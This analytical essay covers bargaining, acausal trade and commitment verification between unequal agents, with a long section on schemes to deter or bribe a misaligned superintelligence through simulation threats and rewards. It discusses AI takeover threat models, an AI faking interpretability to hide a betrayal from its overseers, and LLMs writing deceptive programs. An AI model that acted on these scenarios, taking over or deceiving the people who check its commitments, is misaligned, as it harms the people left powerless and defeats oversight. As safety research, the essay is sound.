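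Filan took part in an open tournament on the prediction site Manifold, where players wrote short JavaScript programs that could read each other's code and had to finish within a time limit. Many programs just searched the opponent's code for a piece of text that meant it would cooperate. Each person could submit up to three programs, and Filan realized afterwards that two of them could have helped the third by cooperating with it and defecting against everyone else. Readable code can make it easier to form a clique as well as to cooperate widely.

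Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament, around 2014, in which many programs also searched their opponents' code for particular words. The winner, as far as Oesterheld remembers, contained those words and defected anyway. In 2025, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had large language models write programs for games of this kind. Some of the programs cooperated, some maximized their own payoff, and some were deceptive.

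## Commitments between agents that never meet

Some writers argue that agents can cooperate without any contact, even the contact needed to read each other's code, as long as each can work out what the other would do. In *acausal trade*, each side does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same in return. Neither can complain or retaliate if its prediction is wrong. If such trade works, a weak agent might get good treatment from a strong one it could never reach, and the two might settle the terms before either knew which was stronger.

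### A pact made before anyone knows who is stronger

*The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a short story that Scott Alexander wrote in the early 2010s and reposted in 2017, is about a superintelligence called 9-tsiak. The universe is already 12.8 billion years old when 9-tsiak wakes up, so it concludes that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence. Any rival with even a few days' head start would be unbeatable. 9-tsiak can't contact this "older brother", so it builds a model of it and negotiates with the model. It begins by threatening to ruin everything its rival values within a parsec, about three light years, unless the rival leaves it some space.

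The model answers that it is scared too. It may be the oldest superintelligence, but it could not know that when it woke up, and it spent its first milliseconds planning its surrender to something older. Both would therefore accept a pact that whichever turns out to be stronger will spare the weaker, if the weaker has made the same commitment. The stronger might leave the weaker its own star system, or both might adopt a blend of their goals, which Alexander calls a "values handshake".

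Alexander's example has two civilizations at about the same stage, at stars a thousand light years apart. A superintelligence created at one star may be the first, but the other star may have produced one at any time in the last thousand years, and the news would not have arrived yet. Suppose each superintelligence has a 50% chance of being the stronger, and the stronger can seize both stars. The pact guarantees each of them one star instead of an even chance of two or none.

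An agent that values every star equally expects one star on average from either the pact or an even gamble, so the slightest advantage would make it prefer to gamble. One reader of the story points out that such a machine, if it wanted paperclips, would choose a 50.001% chance of a universe full of them over the certainty of half a universe. The pact suits an agent that values each additional star less than the one before. If it values its holdings at the square root of the number of stars, two stars are worth 1.41 to it, so an even gamble is worth 0.71 and the pact is worth 1. It would accept the pact unless its chance of being the stronger was above 71%.

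The pact is also more attractive when conquest is wasteful. In the running game, an agent whose chance of being the stronger is w gets 3w on average if the strong take and 2 if they spare. It therefore prefers the pact when w is below two thirds, even if it values each extra unit as much as the last.

Developers may be able to influence how willing an AI system is to take such gambles. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training systems to value additional resources less the more they have, so that they would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. This is meant to make misaligned systems willing to accept modest payments instead of rebelling, but it would also give them more reason to accept Alexander's pact.

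Once the agents learn which of them is stronger, the stronger one still gets 3 by taking and 2 by sparing, so the pact works only if each agent commits before finding out, or reasons as though it had. 9-tsiak also negotiates with a model of an older brother that it built itself. If the real older brother committed to killing every rival it met, 9-tsiak's restraint towards others would gain it nothing. One reader of the story recommends that policy, arguing that an agent that kills all its younger brothers will remain the oldest it knows of. Another replies that such an agent would be in trouble if it ever met someone stronger.

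### A demand on behalf of agents that do not exist

The modeled older brother then also asks 9-tsiak to spare any biological civilization that might one day create it, since it can't pursue its goals if it never exists. 9-tsiak refuses at first because "nonexistent beings hold no leverage". The older brother replies that if it does come to exist, it will destroy any superintelligence that would not have spared its creators. 9-tsiak objects that once the older brother exists, it will have no reason to carry out the threat. The older brother cites Parfit's hitchhiker and says that it will act as though its choice could still determine whether it came into existence.

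9-tsiak gives in and even agrees to hide its engineering from young civilizations. In the story, this explains why people see no sign of aliens, though they would also see none if aliens didn't exist.

This second demand is much weaker than the first. One reader argues that an AI can't punish anyone if its creators were destroyed before they built it, so it is sensible to make peace with existing AIs and conquer everyone else before they can build competitors. That overlooks potential agents that do come to exist, some of which might punish on principle. But then the weak are protected by existing agents that judge others by how they treated the weak, so this protection requires the same one-in-two chance of a stronger judge as the chain of civilizations. Punishment may also be dangerous, because an AI that has conquered many young civilizations could have more resources than the one that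 wants to punish it.

The second demand matters most to people, because they would be the biological civilization. It protects them only because they might build a superintelligence. Hume's creatures, whose minds are too weak to build one, would get no protection from it. It also gives an AI built on Earth little reason to spare its own makers, since they have already built it.

### Superrational cooperation

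Alexander's agents cooperate because they reason alike in the same situation. Douglas Hofstadter named this idea *superrationality* in 1983, and Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) explains it with a version of Hofstadter's game. Twenty people receive the same letter and reply without consulting each other. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the other 19 people $2, and anyone who defects gets $5. Each person gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and only $5 if all defect.

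Now suppose the letter says that Hofstadter chose all 20 because they think alike about strange problems. A player who decides to cooperate then has reason to expect more of the others to do the same. If this decision raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by d, that increase is worth 19 × 2 × d = 38d dollars to the player, which is more than $5 when d is above about 13%.

The player's choice doesn't cause the others' choices, so causal decision theorists say that any correlation between them should make no difference to what the player does. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends this answer for a prisoner's dilemma between two embezzlers who are alike but know little about how the other decides. It argues that their situation is more like an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem than the standard one, and that each should defect. An agent that accepted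 this argument would take from weaker agents no matter how many others reasoned the same way.

Language models also disagree about the question, and the same model can give different answers. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told models how similar the other player in a prisoner's dilemma was to them. At 80% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes assumed an 80% chance that the other player would make the same choice. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so it cooperated. On another occasion, it reasoned that both players would see that defecting was better whatever the other did, so it defected. It gave the same reason for defecting against a player that was 100% similar.

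Another model cooperated when the similarity was only 60%, because it took the figure to mean that its own choice changed the other player's probability of cooperating by 60 percentage points. Cooperating is worthwhile in this game only if it makes the other player at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate. A similarity of 60% is enough under the second model's interpretation, but Haiku's requires 75%. If a model reasons differently on different occasions, even an exact copy of it may be an unreliable partner.

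Oesterheld applies superrationality to agents that can never interact, because they live too far apart or in different universes. Suppose an agent that cares only about reducing suffering has almost eliminated it nearby. It could reduce suffering a little more, for a gain of 1, or create something that distant agents value at 100, such as a society that makes interesting art. Somewhere else, an art lover may have plenty of art and an easy way to reduce suffering. If both reason alike, each does better by helping the other's cause. This requires both to care about what happens in places they will never see and to be able to guess what the other wants.

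### What unequal power does to it

Oesterheld argues that superrational cooperation, unlike ordinary trade, doesn't require an agent to be repaid by those it helps. In a game called the donation ladder, players stand in a long line and don't know their positions. Each can give the next player $5 or keep $2. A player can't benefit the previous player, but that player is in almost the same situation and will probably make the same choice. Giving pays if it makes the previous player's gift at least 40 percentage points more likely.

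Oesterheld suggests that a powerful civilization that discovers a primitive one may be in a similar position, with stronger civilizations above it. In the running game, as in the chain of ever stronger civilizations, the choice to spare must make a stronger agent at least 50 percentage points more likely to show mercy. But here the stronger agent doesn't need to see a record of that choice. It spares the weaker agent because it reasons about those below it in the same way the weaker agent does.

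If the players learn their positions on the ladder, cooperation can unravel from the top, as it can in the chain of civilizations when everyone knows who is strongest. Oesterheld notes that civilizations might hide from each other partly to keep everyone uncertain about who is strongest. Cooperation can also survive if the players are *updateless*, meaning they follow the policy they would have chosen before learning their positions. This is hardest for the strongest agent, which has to give something up even though it knows that nobody will ever have power over it.

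Even if nobody nearby can help or harm an agent with no master, distant agents might advance its goals where they live. Oesterheld's argument could therefore give such an agent a reason to be kind, which the chain argument could not, provided that the agent cares about distant places and thinks its choices have enough counterparts there.

However, Oesterheld argues that cooperators can safely exclude anyone who doesn't cooperate superrationally at all, because every superrational agent knows that such a rule won't exclude it. The rule would exclude animals and many people. Oesterheld warns against excluding anyone else, because an agent that looks for rules that exclude others to its own advantage should expect others to do the same.

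Unequal agents may also disagree about what counts as the same choice. In a symmetrical game, equal treatment is the obvious solution, but it is not obvious how much a galactic civilization and a planet should each give the other. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses the word "superrationalizing" for when an agent thinks it is following a fair general rule but is really following one that favours itself. For example, a strong agent might decide that cooperators owe each other only what is convenient, and expect everyone to accept this. But if the rule appealed to it because it was strong, its choice is little evidence of what agents in other positions will do. The essay concludes that such asymmetries make this kind of cooperation messy but not impossible.

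### Promises to test AI systems in simulations

People who fear that an AI system will take over have no reason to think it will see them as fellow superrational agents. Another proposal is to make the AI doubt whether it has really taken over. Rolf Nelson promised in 2007 that if people succeeded in building a friendly AI, it would later create copies of the rogue AIs that might have existed instead. It would put each copy in a simulated world and switch off any copy that destroyed its simulated humanity. A real rogue AI that knew of this promise could not be sure it wasn't one of the copies.

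Suppose a rogue AI wants only to finish a long calculation, and destroying humanity for materials would raise its chance of finishing from 99% to 100%. If it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that it is in one of Nelson's simulations, sparing people gives it a better chance of finishing. But an AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible loses nothing when someone switches off a simulation, because it couldn't have made real paperclips there.

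Nelson notes in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) that the philosopher Adam Elga had discussed a similar idea in 2004. In Elga's thought experiment, Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the original or a copy that will be tortured unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but was not entirely comfortable with that result. Nelson thought the chance of deterring an AI this way was small but not negligible. An AI might destroy the world before considering whether that world was simulated, or have a built-in belief that it was real. It might also refuse on principle to let anyone manipulate it, or care only about things outside any simulation.

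Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name *anthropic capture*, where an AI takes the chance of being in a simulation so seriously that it tries to please whoever might be running it. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) addresses the AI directly, with around 40 arguments for sparing people. Turchin expects a young AI to read the message because the AI will want to learn about itself. Turchin asks for about a millionth of the AI's resources, which would be the energy of 100,000 stars if the AI controlled a galaxy.

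If each of 40 independent arguments had a 1% chance of being right, there would be a 33% chance that at least one was right. But many of Turchin's arguments depend on someone watching the AI, so they may fail together. The AI could also invent equally unlikely reasons to kill people. Turchin replies that the two cases are not symmetrical because an AI that spares people can still change its mind later, whereas killing them is irreversible. This gives the AI a reason to wait, but less reason to commit itself permanently. Turchin estimates that publishing the message improved humanity's chances of survival by about 1%.

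### Ten planets for one

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) replaces Nelson's threat with a reward. If people succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their goals, they will spend a small part of their resources on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. To earn the reward, an AI that takes over one of these simulated worlds must leave people alive and free, and alter its own code so that it will never harm them, before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. The simulators will then reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets.

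| The AI's choice | If it is in a simulation | If it is in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Spare Earth | Gains 10 planets | Gives up 1 planet |
| Take Earth | Gains nothing | Gives up nothing |

Suppose the AI wants as many real planets as possible and gives a probability p to being in such a simulation. Sparing Earth gains it 10p planets on average and costs it 1 − p, so it accepts when

10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11.

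A real AI that accepts can go on to conquer the rest of the universe. It may become more and more certain that its world is real, but by then it will have bound itself to leave Earth alone.

The probability that the AI is in a simulation depends on how often people succeed and how many simulations they run. Let f be the share of histories in which they keep control of AI, and let n be the number of simulations they run in each of those. A real AI takes over in the remaining 1 − f. There are then fn simulated takeovers for every 1 − f real ones, so the AI accepts when 10fn is greater than 1 − f. If people succeed half the time, one simulation per success is enough. If they succeed 1% of the time, they need 10 simulations per success and must give up 100 planets.

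Uncertainty lets the two sides trade across histories that can't communicate, but the survivors must still give up, on average, at least one planet for every planet they save, as they would if they could trade openly. Running twice as many simulations and offering half as much in each would not reduce the total they give up.

Matolcsi suggests a different offer for an AI that cares mainly about its own survival. If it hands power to a successor that shares human goals, the simulators will guarantee its survival. If it only leaves people alone, they will give it a 50% chance of survival, and if it harms people needlessly, at most a 25% chance. Suppose the AI believes that handing over power in the real world would carry a 5% risk of its own destruction, while keeping power would be safe. It should hand over power if 0.5p is greater than 0.05(1 − p), which is again true when p is above 1/11.

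### Where the payment comes from

Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, had already argued that such bargains would not save people. An AI that uses a logical decision theory cooperates when doing so gets it more of what it wants, not out of kindness, so somebody has to give it something it values in return.

Suppose an AI gives people half the universe in the hope of a reward, and they use their half to run simulations and pay the AI 1% of the universe. The AI ends up with 51%, but it could have kept 100% by giving them nothing. Soares argues that people can't buy a share of the universe with part of that same share. Matolcsi agrees, which is why the 10 planets come from histories where people never lost control.

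Soares also expects threats to fail. People could threaten to create many copies of an AI and mistreat them unless it gives in, but giving in would invite everyone else to threaten it too. To influence an AI with a policy of refusing, people would have to be willing to carry out the threat even when they knew it had no effect, and people who make a threat because it might work don't intend to do that. Matolcsi rejects threats on moral grounds as well, and promises even uncooperative AIs a comfortable retirement on a server.

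The survival offer is harder to classify. The AIs in the simulations would never have existed without it, so even a 25% chance of survival may look like a gift to them. But an AI that thinks of itself as the original, and sees people creating copies in order to switch some of them off, might call the offer a threat.

### Why reward mercy?

Soares also objects that simulators might want anything. They could reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for making corkscrews. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that some alien might be upset if the AI did *not* kill people. Rewards unrelated to people don't affect the AI's choice, but rewards for harming people do. Suppose the AI sees a 15% chance that its simulators will give it 10 planets for mercy and a 6% chance that they will give it 10 for cruelty. On average,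 mercy then gains it 0.9 planets and loses it 0.79. If the chance of cruel simulators rises to 8%, mercy gains it only 0.7 planets and loses it 0.77, so the AI takes Earth.

Matolcsi answers that people's descendants have an unusually good reason to simulate Earth at this moment. Matolcsi also intends the essay as evidence to any AI that reads it that some people want to make the payment. Soares had also objected that the survivors would not know which of many possible AIs had killed people elsewhere, or what it wanted. In Matolcsi's version they don't need to know, because they can watch the AI in each simulation and pay it in planets that it can use as it likes.

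The AI might also be able to tell that its world is real. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a superintelligence making a trade on the stock market and seeing a billion human trades in response, which would be very hard to fake. Matolcsi expects that a civilization with the resources of many galaxies could fake this, especially since it could tamper with the AI's senses and even its thoughts. The AI must also decide before it is intelligent enough to run thorough tests. But a young AI in a hurry may take over violently before it thinks about simulators, and Matolcsi accepts that the offer would not stop it from killing many people if this helped it win.

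### Seventy-five coincidences

The most damaging objection concerns f, the share of histories in which people succeed. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every quantum event splits history into branches. Someone who gives people a 20% chance of success might only be unsure whether they succeed in nearly all branches or fail in nearly all of them. Soares guesses that the outcome is already largely settled. If success would take 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, people succeed in only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches, about one in 4 × 10²².

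*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), a later proposal of the same kind, puts the number of stars within Earth's reach at about 10²². Multiplying the two gives

2⁻⁷⁵ × 10²² ≈ 0.26.

If the survivors gave away every star they could ever reach, they could buy about a quarter of one star for those who failed.

A quarter of a star still has much more mass than a planet. The Sun has about 333,000 times the mass of Earth, so if the AI cares only about the amount of matter, the survivors could save Earth with about one part in 88,000 of what they had. Seventeen more coincidences would leave them unable to do even that.

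But the AI may lose more from delay than from leaving Earth's matter unused. It could start expanding sooner if it turned the whole planet into a factory, and the philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that each year of delay puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. The AI would therefore lose about 2 trillion stars to a year's delay. If people succeed in 1% of histories, the survivors could compensate the AI with about one part in 50 million of their resources, which Matolcsi thinks they could spare. If success is 33 coincidences away, full compensation would take more than everything they had.

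Matolcsi replies that the AI only needs to think that civilizations roughly like this one sometimes succeed, so f could cover histories that diverged from ours 200 years ago, not just those that start from today's position. Simulators could also include worlds where people were even less prepared, so that an AI surrounded by incompetent humans would suspect that more competent ones were simulating it. Or they could alter a simulated AI's calculations to make success look impossible, which would give a real AI reason to distrust the same result.

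Widening the group of histories is a reasonable answer to the claim that the outcome is already settled, but it makes the survivors less like the people they are supposed to save. A civilization that diverged 200 years ago contains none of the people alive today and has no more reason to rescue them than to rescue any other strangers.

### Why the survivors might not pay

Matolcsi concedes that for every Earth that survives elsewhere, the successful civilization has to give a paperclip maker planets it could have filled "with wonder and joy". Someone who wants only to maximize the total amount of good would do better to keep the planets. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* makes the same point about people who care about how many copies of themselves survive, because the survivors could make new copies with fewer resources than they would need to save the doomed ones. Matolcsi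 wants to give up the planets anyway, out of the ordinary wish that friends and their children should not be killed.

That wish may fade once the danger has passed. In a later comment, Matolcsi says that a million years after a safe outcome, giving up 10 planets to save one would no longer seem worthwhile, and he describes the commitment as "my current self yelling at my future self". Like Parfit's motorist once home, the survivors would already be safe, and nobody in the other histories could find out whether they had kept their promise. The AI has to predict whether they will, which depends on whether enough of them are the kind of people who keep such promises. Matolcsi thinks a small minority would be enough to supply what was promised.

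*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 Redwood Research essay by Ryan Greenblatt, treats acausal trade as one of several small motives that might lead an AI to keep people alive, along with a slight concern for people that training left in the AI and the prospect of selling them to kind aliens. Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would take well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, so a tiny motive could be enough unless the AI was impatient or racing rivals. If misaligned AI systems took over, Greenblatt expects that about half of all people would die and puts the chance of extinction at around 25%. A reader who accepts much of this reasoning is far less hopeful and gives only about a 1% chance that trade with more successful human branches would make an AI care.

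### Karma tests

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* tries to address the case of an AI that can prove humans could never have won. If humans lose in every history, there are no survivors to reward it. The paper therefore proposes simulating worlds where even logic seems different. The simulators can't make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they can edit the simulated creatures' thoughts so that the creatures never notice a contradiction. In one example, old women who have mastered magic rule the world, and whenever they reason about the universe, they conclude that magic must exist.

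These rulers believe that nobody could challenge them. The simulators later give a share of the real world's resources to rulers who are kind to weaker agents. Cruel rulers get no reward, but the simulators don't punish them severely, since the simulators might be in a test themselves. A real AI that had heard of such tests could not fully trust its proof that it was alone. Under the proposal, the AI would spend a billionth of the universe, about 10 trillion stars, on weaker agents. If the reward for passing was as large as the AI's own universe, this would be worthwhile if the chance of being in a test was slightly more than one in a billion.

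Nelson and Matolcsi want to reward AIs for sparing humans, whereas a karma test rewards kindness to all weaker agents. It could therefore protect even Hume's creatures, who will never win in any history. The testers would reward kindness because they value justice, or because they hope someone stronger will spare them.

One critic replies that a superintelligence learns very little about how common such tests are elsewhere from people running them to trick it, because a powerful civilization that had no trouble with its own AI would have no reason to run any. The proposal's defence is that any group that fears total defeat has a motive to run them, whatever the conflict is about.

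Matolcsi raises a harder objection in the same discussion. An AI that doubts logic itself has no idea who its simulators are or what they want. They might care about octopuses, or be crystal people who want it to preserve every rock. Nor is it clear why the AI should protect only agents that already exist instead of creating new ones, a question the older brother's second demand also raises. The reply is that the universe has room for the AI to be kind to humans, octopuses and insects. Matolcsi answers that there isn't enough room once "agent" and "existing" can mean almost anything. The AI could favour rules with short descriptions, such as kindness to existing agents, but it would have no reason to think that beings with a different logic preferred such rules.

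Matolcsi recommends starting with partners whose wishes are easier to guess. The first deals would be between the people and AIs that won in branches of history that split off recently, perhaps on the day ChatGPT came out. These winners could then bargain together with more distant branches, and eventually with worlds where logic seems different, though Matolcsi sees a decent chance that this last step would not work at all. Soares expects the nearest branches to have failed for the same reasons as this one, so the partners who are easiest to understand may have the least to offer.

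## Checking whether a commitment is real

An agent can only guess whether people in another history will keep their word. Agents that meet can check, so the value of a promise between them depends on how well they do it. Suppose the weaker agent in the running game says it has locked 1.5 units of its harvest in a chest that will open for the stronger agent at the end of the year. The chest may be empty. The weaker agent's brother may control the barn without having agreed to the deal, or a son who made no promise may inherit the farm before then. The terms may also cover the wrong thing, since a promise of fifteen sacks is worth little if nobody said what would be in them.

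The check must also affect how the stronger agent acts. If the stronger agent would spare anyone who showed it a chest, full or empty, filling the chest wastes 1.5 units. The weaker agent has a reason to make a real commitment only if a false one would lead to worse treatment.

### A follower who is sure of the answer

Schelling held that a commitment works only if the other side reliably learns of it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of committing first disappears if this information is even slightly unreliable.

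In the chest example, the weaker agent decides in private whether to lock up the payment. The stronger agent then inspects the chest, gets the right answer 99 times in 100, and chooses whether to spare or take. Each cell of the table lists the stronger agent's payoff, then the weaker agent's.

| | Stronger agent spares | Stronger agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| Payment locked up | 3.5, 0.5 | 3, 0 |
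| Chest empty | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

When an inspection can be wrong, the only stable result in pure strategies is that the stronger agent ignores it and takes. There is no equilibrium in which the weaker agent always locks up the payment, because the stronger agent would then expect a full chest. If the chest seemed empty, it would conclude that the inspection had gone wrong and spare the weaker agent anyway. The weaker agent could therefore leave the chest empty and keep 2 units instead of 0.5. A perfect inspection avoids this problem because nobody can mistake a full chest for an empty one.

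Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. They showed that the game Bagwell analysed always has a mixed equilibrium close to the result with perfect observation, as long as the noise is small. The chest game has one too. If ε is the chance of an error, the weaker agent's odds of committing rather than cheating are 2(1 − ε) to ε. The stronger agent always spares when it sees a payment, and when it sees an empty chest it spares with probability

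(1 − 5ε) / (4 − 5ε).

With an error rate of 1%, the weaker agent commits 99.5% of the time, and the stronger one spares about 24% of those whose chests look empty. Cheats are so rare that two thirds of the chests that look empty are really full, and at those odds the stronger agent expects 3 units whether it spares or takes. Over the game, the stronger agent gets 3.49 on average and the weaker one gets 0.496, so the noise barely lowers either payoff.

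The equilibrium disappears when the inspection errs one time in five. A cheat then expects to gain 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units from passing undetected, as much as an honest agent expects from passing, 0.8 × 0.5. Lowering the payment from 1.5 to 1.1 would raise this error limit to 31%, because the weaker agent would gain more from an honest deal. A stronger agent that can't inspect reliably therefore has a reason to ask for a smaller payment.

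*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the reassurance to games with any number of players. In games without special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome survives when the noise is small. But the equilibrium where nobody commits also survives, and theory alone does not determine which one people will reach.

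Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this on 120 economics students in Berlin. Half were leaders, who chose whether to commit, and half were followers, who received a report of the leader's choice. Whether the report was true was determined by drawing numbered chips from an urn. Nobody met the same opponent twice. If the leader committed and the follower gave way, the leader earned 4.80 German marks and the follower 2.40. In the equilibrium that remains under Bagwell's argument, the leader earned 3.20 and the follower 4.80. A leader who did not commit earned 6.40 if the follower gave way anyway, and Bagwell's argument depends on that temptation.

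| Chance of a false report | Leaders who committed in round 1 | Leaders who committed in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

A little noise therefore did no harm. Huck and Müller think that some leaders in the group without noise got bored and tried something different. With 10% noise, the students' play was close to Bagwell's prediction at first and then moved away from it. In a further session of ten rounds at that noise level, 3 of 11 leaders committed in the first round and 9 of 11 in each of the last three.

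This result arose because followers trusted the reports. Across all the noisy sessions, followers who heard that the leader had committed refused to give way in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned to count on this. These followers had a motive to disregard the report, since they lost money when the leader committed. In the running game, the stronger agent gains from a true commitment, which should make it more willing to act on what it sees. However, the students needed practice, and the payoffs were small.

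### The price of looking

A follower who is already sure what the leader did has no reason to pay to check either. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader's action reduces the payoffs to what they would be if nobody could observe it. In the running game, however, when the stronger agent could pay to simulate the weaker one, a deal survived as long as the cost was below one third, because the weaker agent cheated just often enough to make simulation worthwhile. *The Fragility of Commitment* likewise finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than perfectly rational, because a follower who expects occasional mistakes has a reason to check for them.

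The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can observe. Morgan and Vardy (2007), in *The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly*, find that commitment loses all its value in a rivalry where the follower can pay to see how much effort the leader has made, but keeps it where the follower can pay to see how effective that effort was. A plausible explanation is that effectiveness depends partly on luck, so the follower learns something by looking even if it has guessed the effort correctly. A weaker agent could use this by placing the proof of its commitment where the stronger agent will look for other reasons. For example, if it stores the payment beside the harvest, a stronger agent that comes to see how good the harvest was will also see the payment.

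### Seeing part of a commitment

Sometimes the other side can see some of an agent's actions perfectly and others not at all. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies a leader who builds a reputation for behaving a certain way, when onlookers cannot tell some of its actions apart. The leader can commit to how often it uses each group of look-alike actions, but within a group it will do whatever suits it best, since nobody would notice. In one example, the leader's payoff is 6.5 if every action is distinguishable, 2 if none is, and 3.5 if onlookers can tell only which of two pairs an action belongs to.

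The decline can also be sudden. One of Conitzer's proofs can be illustrated with a watchman who promises to guard ten gates equally often. A burglar gets 0.55 from an unguarded gate, nothing from a guarded one and 0.5 from staying at home. If the watchman keeps his promise, the burglar expects only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 from an attempt, so he stays at home. Now suppose that two of the gates look the same from outside, and the watchman finds one of them slightly more comfortable to guard. He will never guard the other, and the burglar works this out, goes there and gets 0.55. The promise is now almost worthless, even though onlookers can still verify almost all of it.

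Even a small commitment can be enough if others can see it. Suppose a host with ten gates earns slightly more from robbing a visitor than from letting them come and go safely. A visitor gets 1 from a safe visit, 0 from being robbed and 0.95 from staying away. If nobody can see which gate the host is watching, the host will try to be wherever visitors arrive, so they face at least a one-in-ten chance of robbery. A visit is then worth at most 0.9 to them on average, less than the 0.95 from staying away, so they don't come and the host earns nothing. If the host can visibly keep away from just one gate, everyone uses that gate, and the host earns almost the maximum.

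To see which pattern is typical, Conitzer generated 1,000 games with random payoffs at each of several sizes. Most of the value of commitment came from the first distinction that onlookers could make. That is encouraging for a strong agent that can offer only a crude sign of restraint. But random payoffs are a poor guide when an agent wants to break a promise without detection, because it will look for the violations that onlookers can't detect. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, add that some kinds of partial commitment leave the leader with less than the worst it could get if both sides moved at the same time.

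### Imitators

Cheats deliberately cause errors that favour them, unlike chance errors, which favour no one. The economist Robert Frank modelled this kind of deception in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). His cooperators feel enough guilt or sympathy to stay honest even when they would gain by cheating. These feelings show in the face and voice and are hard to fake. Imitators copy the signs imperfectly, but telling them apart from real cooperators takes effort.

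In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a cooperator can give up 0.2 to scrutinize potential partners and be certain of finding another cooperator, which leaves 1.8. A cooperator who accepts the first partner to come along expects 2h, where h is the share of cooperators in the population. Scrutiny is therefore worthwhile when h is below 90%.

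| Share of sincere people | What cooperators do | Cooperators get | Imitators get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Scrutinize | 1.8 | 1 |
| 95% | Trust everyone | 1.9 | 2.9 |

When 80% of people are sincere, the sincere people check their partners, so imitators can play only with each other and the sincere share grows. At 95%, nobody checks, and the share of imitators grows. Either way, the sincere share moves back towards 90%. In general, the share of imitators settles at the payoff a sincere person gives up by checking, divided by the payoff they lose by meeting an imitator. Here that is 0.2 ÷ 2, or 10%.

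If scrutiny took no effort, imitators would vanish. If they could copy the signs perfectly, they would always earn 1 more than sincere people, and sincerity would die out. Between these extremes some imitators always remain, because people stop checking when imitators are very rare. A trader can tolerate one bad partner in ten, but someone deciding whether to give power to an agent that might turn on them can't accept those odds, because they may not get a second chance.

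### Telling a loyal mind from a traitor

Soares argues that people bargaining with a powerful AI would be worse off than Frank's cooperators. In Soares's example, people are holding an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and would release it in return for half the universe. They study its code without fully understanding it and estimate a 50% chance that it would keep its side of the deal, so releasing it is worth a quarter of the universe to them. They expect less from whatever AI someone builds next, so they release it.

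People would have released a traitor too, because they cannot tell it from a loyal AI. Once released, an AI that shares the universe with people ends with half of it and one that does not ends with all of it, so the AI gains nothing from loyalty and keeps everything. Let a be the chance that people release a loyal AI, and b the chance that they release a traitor. A loyal AI's expected share of the universe is a/2 and a traitor's is b, so loyalty is the better choice only if people are more than twice as likely to release a loyal AI as a traitor.

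The running game gives a similar condition when the weaker agent has to pay its 1.5 units in advance. As before, the stronger agent then gets 3.5 by keeping its word, 3.75 by breaking it and 3 if the weaker agent refuses to pay. If a and b are now the chances that the weaker agent accepts a loyal partner and a traitor, loyalty pays when

3 + 0.5a > 3 + 0.75b, or a > 1.5b.

A weaker agent that accepts 90% of loyal partners must therefore accept fewer than 60% of traitors. This standard isn't very demanding, but the weaker agent has a reason not to apply it. It loses everything if it refuses, so it does better to accept even a partner it thinks has only a 5% chance of being loyal. But if it accepts everyone, the stronger agent does best by betraying it. To give the stronger agent a reason to be loyal, the weaker one must be willing to turn away partners who fail the check, even though doing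 so won't save it.

Soares gives several reasons to expect people to fail at checking whether an AI's commitment is real. A loyal AI gains by making itself easy to understand, but an AI gains more by seeming easy to understand when it isn't. It could also keep a few parts of its mind too obscure for people to follow but easy for an advanced alien to read, then deal honestly with the alien and cheat the people. Even people who found a commitment in its code would need to know what the AI had committed to, which might be a pile of paperclips shaped vaguely like human beings. They would also need to know that no hidden part of the AI would later overwrite the commitment.

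People could ask for less. If they wanted only 1% of the universe, an AI would gain more by being loyal even if traitors passed the check 98% as often as loyal minds. Soares replies that the AI makes its decision after its release, when it can see how people checked. If it sees that they looked in the wrong place, it knows that its loyalty made no difference to their choice to release it. Soares thinks a superintelligence could become so sure of this that it would not be worthwhile for it to give up even one star.

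Weaker parties who can verify the bargain don't need it, because anyone who could read a mind well enough to know that it would honour a complicated bargain could probably build a mind that treats people well without one. For example, they might keep the first AI switched off unless it wrote verifiable code for a new AI that would use 0.1% of the universe for paperclips and the rest for human purposes.

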